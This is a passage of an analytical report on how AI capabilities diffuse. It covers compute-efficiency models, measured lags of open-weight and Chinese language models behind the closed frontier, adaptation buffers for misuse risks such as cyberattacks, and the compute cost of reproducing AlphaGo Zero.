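Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this idea into a short formal model. A developer spends i dollars on training compute, the arithmetic operations that go into training. The hardware of the day converts the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day convert those operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together, the two steps give

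p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_c is the developer's compute efficiency. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data. A capability, such as writing working code, appears once performance passes some threshold.

Hardware and algorithms improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of reaching 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

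Cheaper training lets more developers afford a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives a developer who keeps spending the same amount a better model, which they call the performance effect. The largest spender also benefits from the performance effect, so it is normally the first to pass each new threshold.

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train when it first becomes possible, and that compute efficiency triples every year. After t years the cost has fallen to 100/3ᵗ million dollars, so a developer with a budget of B million dollars can afford it when

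t = log₃(100 / B)

Three developers whose budgets never change would reach the capability at these times:

| Budget | Time until it can train the capability | What the leader's $100 million buys by then, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the leader) | 0 | $100 million of training |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | $1 billion of training |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | $10 billion of training |

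The capability has spread from one developer to three, but the leader can still afford 10 times as much computing as one follower and 100 times as much as the other. The followers will also wait 2.1 and 4.2 years for every later capability. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of performance, the gap in performance stays constant. If each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, the gap narrows even though the waiting times don't change.

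### When the lead grows and when it disappears

The example assumes that budgets are constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues start from the same assumptions and then relax them.

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the largest spenders' budgets every two years. If only the leader raises its budget at this rate, the developer with $10 million still reaches the original capability after 2.1 years. But by then the leader can afford training that would have cost about $2.1 billion at the start. The follower's wait for new capabilities grows by almost four months each year.

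Keeping algorithms secret has a similar effect. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy limited the followers to doubling their efficiency each year, they would need 3.3 and 6.6 years to reach the original capability.

A ceiling on performance helps followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain while everyone else's costs keep falling. Go may have a practical ceiling, where performance can keep rising but the improvement is of little use. The final AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, but either one could beat any human opponent. Even if DeepMind had kept improving its programs, few people outside computer Go would have had a reason to pay for the difference.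 Customers pay more for better language models, so a lead there has more value.

Publishing a model's weights removes the wait for that model altogether, and the developer can't take them back.

### Open models in continual catch-up

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open language models, described a pattern much like the one in the example in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). He wrote that every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off claims that open models are about to catch up with the best closed ones. He thought these claims were overblown, and that in February 2026 the gap was holding at about six months. Open models do get much better, but "the best closed models keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so open models are always working towards something closed models have already done.

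He expected open models to stay six to nine months behind, partly because the leading American labs understand better which abilities matter in practice. Public tests are easier to prepare for and can make a trailing model look better than it is. Distillation had helped open models keep up, but he thought it would help less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. He expected open models to stay close only in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can check whether code works.

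Lambert was surprised that the gap was not larger, given how much more the American labs could spend. If efficiency triples each year and budgets stay constant, as in the worked example, a six-month lag means that the leader spends only about 1.7 times as much as the follower. Lambert later wrote that Chinese labs had raised orders of magnitude less capital than the American industry. The gap in training compute may be smaller, because Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve and can put more of their computing into training. Even so, a model based on budgets alone would predict a much longer lag. Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that everyone pays the same price for the same performance at a given date, but followers seem to pay less, because they already know what works and can learn from the leader's outputs.

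After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert changed his estimate of the gap to perhaps three to five months in *Kimi K3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. The article attributed part of the Chinese labs' efficiency to their focus on catching up, which is cheaper than inventing the next method. Lambert still expected American companies to make the best models, but he thought K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China would take the lead outright. In September, his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) still recommended the February essay as an explanation of why open models "will constantly be behind".

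The gap's fall from six months or more to about four counts against the claim that it holds steady. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the followers would soon catch up, but one release is weak evidence of a trend. The measured gap falls on the day a strong open model comes out and then grows until the next one, so an estimate made in the week of a release will tend to be low.

### Adaptation buffers

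For some purposes, how long everyone else takes to get a particular ability matters more than who leads. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued this in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track how close companies are to human-level AI by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But to stop amateurs from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to worry about every system that passes a certain level, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

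Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon shrinks every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent controls on AI would also become more invasive and less effective. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

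Toner proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. In cybersecurity, governments could help the operators of power and water systems rebuild their security, and developers could put the best available AI into widely used defensive software. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. She offers these measures as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

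Pilz and colleagues had earlier described a similar "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also prepare for the effects. Toner adds two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's wide release, for example by keeping new models closed for months or years. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

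The length of the buffer matters because defences take time to build. If a country's hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software and the buffer lasts six, they are exposed for a year. That exposure doesn't depend on whether Anthropic or OpenAI built the first model, or on whether the leader has since built something better that the hospitals haven't installed. Toner applies the argument only to misuse, not to competition between great powers, where leading may matter a great deal, or to the danger that people lose control of an AI system.

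Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Anthropic considers to have similar cyber capabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. If the two models are comparable, the buffer lasted a little under five months.

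GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may not be comparable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI, and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would predate Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3. But defenders are in trouble once attackers have a model good enough to break into systems the defenders haven't fixed, even if it doesn't match Mythos Preview.

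### Is a few months' lead enough?

A company with a better model can find and fix flaws first, but a follower a few months behind can still do damage wherever the fixes have not arrived. This is the main objection to taking comfort from the leader's advantage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack a widely used browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The defender's position may be worse in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues note, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

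In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead.

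The wave of reported flaws weakens Lambert's earlier argument, because a quiet month or two after a release is too short a test. The evidence is not conclusive, since a rise in reports can mean that defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, and Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

Another objection is that a shorter lag in months need not mean a smaller gap in ability, because progress may have sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyber abilities fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026. If progress was about 45% faster in the later period, the midpoints of those ranges, 8 and 5.5 months, represent the same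 gap in ability.

The same thing happens in the worked example if efficiency starts growing ninefold a year instead of threefold. The developer with $10 million waits about one year instead of two, although the leader can still afford ten times as much computing. A hospital then has half as long to prepare, even though a company that sells AI may see no change in its advantage.

Faster progress could also make each month of the lead more valuable if, as Anthropic argues, the leader can use its strongest models to help build the next ones. Defenders could use AI to work faster too, but testing a vaccine or replacing the equipment in a power station still takes time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns of an "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and governance fall behind AI progress. It adds that governments may learn of a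 new capability late if a company first uses it only internally, which would leave them less time to prepare before the capability spreads.

Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if progress is very fast. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, the buffer could be close to zero because people would already have the weights.

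## How far open-weight and Chinese language models have trailed the frontier

In Go, about two years passed between the first superhuman program and one that anyone could download, and six and a half months between a published method and a working copy. Since 2022, enough language models have caught up with earlier ones to compare their lags with both intervals. Most measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Estimates of the lag range from two months to more than a year, partly because researchers define and test it differently.

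### Calculating a lag

Suppose that an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some index. If T(S) is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S, then

lag = D − T(S)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

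Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, 52 days after 1 September, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That date is better for judging how far Moonshot trailed Anthropic, while the 64-day figure is better for judging when outsiders could have their own copy.

None of these figures shows how long open models will take to match the current leader. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December, and no open model had reached that score.

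Raschka gives lags for five open-weight models. The dates in the third column follow from his figures.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Closed models reached its level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
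| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

On this index, the lag of a leading open model was about the same in July 2024 as in November 2026. It was longer in between, so the figures show no steady trend.

Even a lag of two or three months can matter a great deal to the companies involved. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. After its first few weeks, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from other companies. If a follower takes three months to match a model, many of that model's customers may already have switched to newer ones.

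### From GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and its largest version was the first open-weight model to come anywhere near the frontier, though it was still well behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on school maths problems, short programming tasks, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They scaled the results so that the best model of the period would score 100 on each test. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 averaged 39.9.

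In Cloutier and colleagues' comparison, open models closed that gap only in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. That was 20 months after ChatGPT appeared and about 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to software developers. The true date is probably earlier, because the comparison included only a few open models from this period. By another measure, an open model had already matched the much stronger GPT-4 in May 2024.

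That measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 about 14 months later. It scores 125, which Epoch AI counts as a match because it treats a difference that small as a tie. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, passed GPT-4 after 16 months with a score of 128. Open models had taken 23 months to match GPT-3. All three intervals are shorter than the two years that superhuman Go took to become downloadable.

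Llama 3.1 405B was therefore 16 months behind GPT-4 but only 71 days behind the frontier on Raschka's list. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The two gaps differ so much because the frontier had moved little since GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI had designed GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Meta could therefore take a long time to match GPT-4 and still be only slightly behind the leaders. Go developers had even more of this advantage because DeepMind had retired AlphaGo.

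### Is the lag shrinking?

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it put the average lag at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1–5.3). For the later estimate, Epoch AI drew one line for the best open score over time and another for the best closed score, then averaged the number of months between them at each level of ability.

The October average goes back to January 2023, so it includes much of the period the older estimate described. Most of the difference between the two must therefore come from their methods, not from open models gaining nine months in a year. Counting near-ties as matches, as with DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, also shortens the lag.

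In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months, using a different kind of average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it matched the best available open model with the most recent closed leader that was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. That two-month difference is twice the apparent one-month rise since October, which was within the earlier estimate's margin of error.

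Cloutier and colleagues found a clearer trend by dividing the record into three eras. The second began with reasoning models and the third with agents that carry out long tasks. They used different benchmarks for each era, because models eventually score too well on old benchmarks to be told apart. For each era, they measured how long open models took to match the first leading model.

| Era | Leading model | Open model that matched it | Time |
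|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to match the leading model halves with each era. Three eras are limited evidence for such a rule, and the halving depends on which model represents the third. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, and matching it took six months, well over half of the second era's 8.5 months. The first interval is also probably too long, for the reason already given.

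The leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, also sped up, together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first. At that rate, they would have released almost three more models in the time Kimi K2.6 took to match Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why one model can have several lags

DeepSeek-V3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found the model, released in December 2024, to be 9.8 months behind. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, it nearly tied with GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores put it above every closed model released before 12 September 2024, a lag of three and a half months.

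The indexes differ because they contain different tests. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used has benchmarks that were still hard for the models of mid-2026. Older models score low on these, and yaroslavvb warns that their ranking is unreliable. Easier tests can distinguish between older models but may not distinguish between newer ones. Artificial Analysis also rescales its index when it changes the benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a score published in 2024 can't be compared with one published in 2026. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem, while yaroslavvb applied a single version of the Intelligence Index to every model.

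These choices can reverse a trend. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag was widest with DeepSeek-V3 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around DeepSeek-R1, released within a month of V3, and had grown since.

Assessments of Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, also varied widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Raschka's index put it 95 days behind the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues say it may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

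### Public and private tests

Developers can prepare for a public benchmark by training on similar tasks, or even on the questions themselves if these end up in the training data. This is much harder with a private benchmark, because the testers keep its questions secret.

The comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, usually at steps of five percentage points. This gave about 110 intervals. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Both lags had grown since early 2025.

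Some of the difference may come from the testing. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and hosting faults can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private maths benchmarks. Both problems would make open models look further behind than they were.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, avoids the hosting problem by downloading the weights of Chinese models and running them on servers it controls. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. That November, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the best Chinese model at the time of its release, also trailed them.

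The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) put a number on the lag: about eight months. To combine its benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five subject areas.

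On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and about two months behind the frontier. CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were close on public maths and science benchmarks. On one set of competition maths problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and Opus 92%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders had mostly not seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 63%.

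GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows a similar pattern:

| Model | Lag from the developer's claims | Lag on the Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Lag from CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months | 2.2 months | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | At most 2 months (coding only) | 3.4 months | About 6 months |

Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. It also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

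CAISI's work is part of NIST's effort to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral party. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, and it checked its setup by reproducing the developers' own scores on some public tests. Cloutier and colleagues independently found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months.

Preparation for public tests is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Several of the public benchmarks had become too easy to show much of a gap. All the leading models scored 90% or more on a set of graduate-level science questions, for example. V4 Pro also trailed Opus on a hard cybersecurity benchmark that CAISI describes as public, scoring 32% to Opus's 46%. Open models may therefore be weaker at certain hard tasks, whether or not the questions are public.

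How well the sceptic's argument from Go holds up depends on which tests are used. If language models are harder to copy than Go programs, copying them should take at least the six and a half months that Facebook needed after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The lags of two to four months on public indexes are well below that minimum. The lags of eight to ten months on private tests are above it, and CAISI's figure of six months for GLM-5.2 is just below. Private tests are the better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar work, so the sceptic's minimum is more plausible than the public indexes suggest.

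Aschenbrenner's forecast has been less accurate. It implied a lag of at least a year by mid-2026, but even the private tests show a shorter one. The best evidence in his favour is that the lag on the 17 benchmarks has grown since early 2025.

### Models that the leaders have not released

All these figures describe the public frontier. If a leader keeps a finished model for h₁ days before releasing it, and the follower keeps its own for h₂ days, then

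lag between the developers = public lag + h₁ − h₂

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. DeepSeek released V2 14 months after GPT-4's release, but if it did so on the day V2's training ended, it finished training about 21 months after OpenAI. Followers also hold models back, but they rarely publish the date training ended, so the gap between training dates usually can't be calculated.

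Longer safety testing by the leaders could make followers seem to catch up faster, because it delays the release from which the lag is counted. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the shorter catch-up times in the agent era. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, about half the delay for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, the lag between the developers themselves has fallen by more than the lag between their public releases.

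Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. The lag measured between public models leaves out unreleased ones, even if their developers use them every day.

### Chinese, American, open and closed

Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models before mid-2024, so it would have been a mistake then to treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same thing, as discussions of the lag often do. On the 17 benchmarks, Chinese open models trailed the frontier by clearly more than open models as a whole until Llama 3.1 came out. Since then, excluding other countries' open models has made almost no difference to the measured lag.

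By December 2026 the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, measured by how long before then a model had first reached each one's level. Amazon's Ergo, the top American open model, scored 323 points on Raschka's index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese open model, had first been reached 93 days before the same date.

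American companies could build better models than the ones whose weights they released. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, but only through an online interface. It scores 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time. The American lag in open models therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish and is weak evidence of their skill.

Chinese companies also keep some models closed, but up to May 2026 these were no better than the open ones. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September 2025, while an open Qwen3 model from two months earlier scored 146. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 and the open Kimi K2.6 scored 152. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons.

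For that period, one figure is a reasonable estimate of both the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag. The two would differ if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. People who want their own copy of a strong model would then wait longer, even if Moonshot and DeepSeek were no further behind the American leaders.

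## The computing cost of copying AlphaGo Zero and of copying a frontier language model

Training a superhuman Go program was extremely expensive at first. AlphaGo Zero used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3 did almost three years later. Sceptics count cheap training among the reasons superhuman Go spread so fast, but training became cheap only after Fine Art, Golaxy and ELF OpenGo had caught up.

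### The largest training runs of their time

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first AI models to use more than 10²³ operations in training. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that both used more than ten times as many operations as any earlier model. Language models first reached 10²³ operations in 2020, with Google's chatbot Meena and then GPT-3.

GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to a calculation in a LessWrong post by alexlyzhov (2021). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites this calculation. Alexlyzhov noted that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three.

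These figures are estimates, because DeepMind never published AlphaGo Zero's total training compute. Tian and colleagues point out that the AlphaGo Zero paper omits the number of machines that played the training games. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That figure is one of a set of OpenAI estimates, which *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* describes as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

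The details DeepMind did publish allow a rough check. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. Its network had 40 blocks of two layers each, and each layer applied 9 × 256 × 256 weights at every one of the board's 361 points. Counting one multiplication and one addition per weight, a single evaluation took about 34 billion operations. If an average game lasted 200 moves, the total was

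29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 34 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 puts the model's training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. AlphaGo Zero therefore used between half as much compute as GPT-3 and about the same amount.

Dollar estimates vary even more. Carey quotes a report that Hassabis said the hardware cost up to $35 million, although DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the same computing at Google's public price of $6.50 an hour would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of the public price, which would put the final training run at about $3 million. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million.

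### What Facebook spent to catch up

Facebook tried to match the smaller, 20-block version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained for three days on 4.9 million games, rather than the version trained for 40 days. By the same arithmetic, training the smaller network took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of GPT-3's total.

Facebook used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks to train the program that beat the professionals. Tian and colleagues changed its code during training, so nobody could have repeated that run exactly. They later trained a second network from scratch for their paper, again on 2,000 GPUs. It passed superhuman level after nine days, and its 20 million games took about 10²³ operations. That is several times the compute DeepMind had used for the network Facebook was copying.

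Wu compares the computing used for three Go programs in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year. The dollar figures below assume $3 per chip-hour, close to the 2018 cloud rental price of an Nvidia V100, the GPU that Facebook and Wu used.

| Program | Main hardware | Chip-years | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 | 359,000 | $1.1 million |
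| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 2,000 V100s for 13–14 days | 74 | 648,000 | $1.9 million |
| KataGo (Wu) | About 27 V100s for 19 days | 1.4 | 12,300 | $37,000 |

The AlphaZero figure is the least certain because an hour on a TPU, Google's own AI chip, is not equivalent to an hour on a V100. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The chips could perform more than a thousand times that many operations in 41 TPU-years, so Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out the self-play games.

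Training Facebook's program took at least as much computing power as training DeepMind's. Facebook caught up quickly because it already owned thousands of suitable chips and was willing to use them on Go, which few others could do. When it released an improved version of the program, Facebook (2019) acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing power to reproduce the results, even with the code. It published the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks partly for that reason.

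Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, suggest that data had been an earlier obstacle. The original AlphaGo learned from hundreds of thousands of games between strong players, which were hard for outsiders to obtain, and they write that attempts to copy it failed until AlphaGo Zero removed the need for such games. That may be true of volunteers, but Tencent's Fine Art was beating Ke Jie online eight months before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. Neither Tencent's costs nor Golaxy's are on record.

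### Sharing the work among volunteers

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto estimated how long it would take to copy AlphaGo Zero on consumer hardware. In October 2017, within days of the paper's publication, he rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers. The card took 9.3 seconds to choose a self-play move, compared with 0.4 seconds at DeepMind. At 200 moves a game, the 29 million games used to train AlphaGo Zero would take about 1,700 years on one card.

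In *Zero performance*, Pascutto (2017) estimated that copying AlphaGo Zero would take 1,700 years of computing, and asked other Go programmers to find a mistake in his calculation. He wanted to share the work among volunteers, but he expected only 10 to 80 people to join, so it would still take 20 to 170 years. The other programmers offered no correction but suggested starting smaller. A network with half the blocks and half the width would need an eighth of the computation, and using 400 simulations a move instead of 1,600 would cut it by another factor of four. Together, these changes reduced the estimate to about 53 years. Pascutto thought that ten people could then get some results within months, and that the games they produced could later help train a larger network.

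For Leela Zero, volunteers ran a program that played games on their own computers and uploaded the results to a central server, which used them to train the next network. Self-play suits this arrangement because each game is independent, so a slow home connection does little harm. Ordinary pretraining of a language model is harder to divide up because the chips have to exchange updates to the same weights throughout.

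Volunteers made Leela Zero affordable, but progress was slow. Wu wrote on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, that it took more than a year to reach top levels. Facebook reached that level first. Leela Zero then learned partly from games played by Facebook's networks, so the volunteers' progress also depended on a rich company's computing.

### How KataGo made training cheaper

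KataGo's final network was the same size as ELF OpenGo's, and both programs used the same kind of GPU, so nearly all of the fiftyfold reduction in computing came from better methods and more efficient software.

One improvement addressed a conflict in AlphaZero's training between playing many games and searching deeply. The network learns to predict the winner from a single result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, but it learns to choose moves from search results, which are useful only if the search is deep. Wu had KataGo search deeply on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and used only the deep searches as training data. For most of the run, deep searches were limited to 1,000 simulations and quick ones to 200, an average of 400 per move, which is a quarter of ELF OpenGo's 1,600.

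Wu also changed how KataGo explored unusual moves. AlphaZero adds random noise so that its search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise skip, but it then trains the network to imitate these moves even when they turn out to be bad. KataGo gives each move it tries a minimum number of simulations, so that the search can recognize a good one. Before training, it removes the extra simulations from moves that turned out to be bad.

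Global pooling improved the network itself. Each layer of a Go network processes small neighbourhoods of the board, so information takes many layers to cross it. With global pooling, KataGo calculates averages and maximums over the whole board at several stages and feeds them back to every point. This helps with ko, a Go rule under which a fight in one corner can depend on threats elsewhere.

KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points in that corner identifies the mistake, which the loss alone would not.

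Wu measured the effect of each method by removing only that method, training for about two days, and estimating how much longer the weakened program would need to reach the same strength.

| Method | Specific to Go? | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | No | 1.37 times |
| Forced trials and pruned move targets | No | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | No | 1.60 times |
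| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |

Together, the general methods cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones by about 2.6, for a total factor of about 9.1. That leaves more than a fivefold reduction to explain. Wu suspected that several of the methods help more in longer runs and that software differences explain some of the rest. KataGo also started with a smaller network, which needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation, and switched to the full-size network only after seven and a half days.

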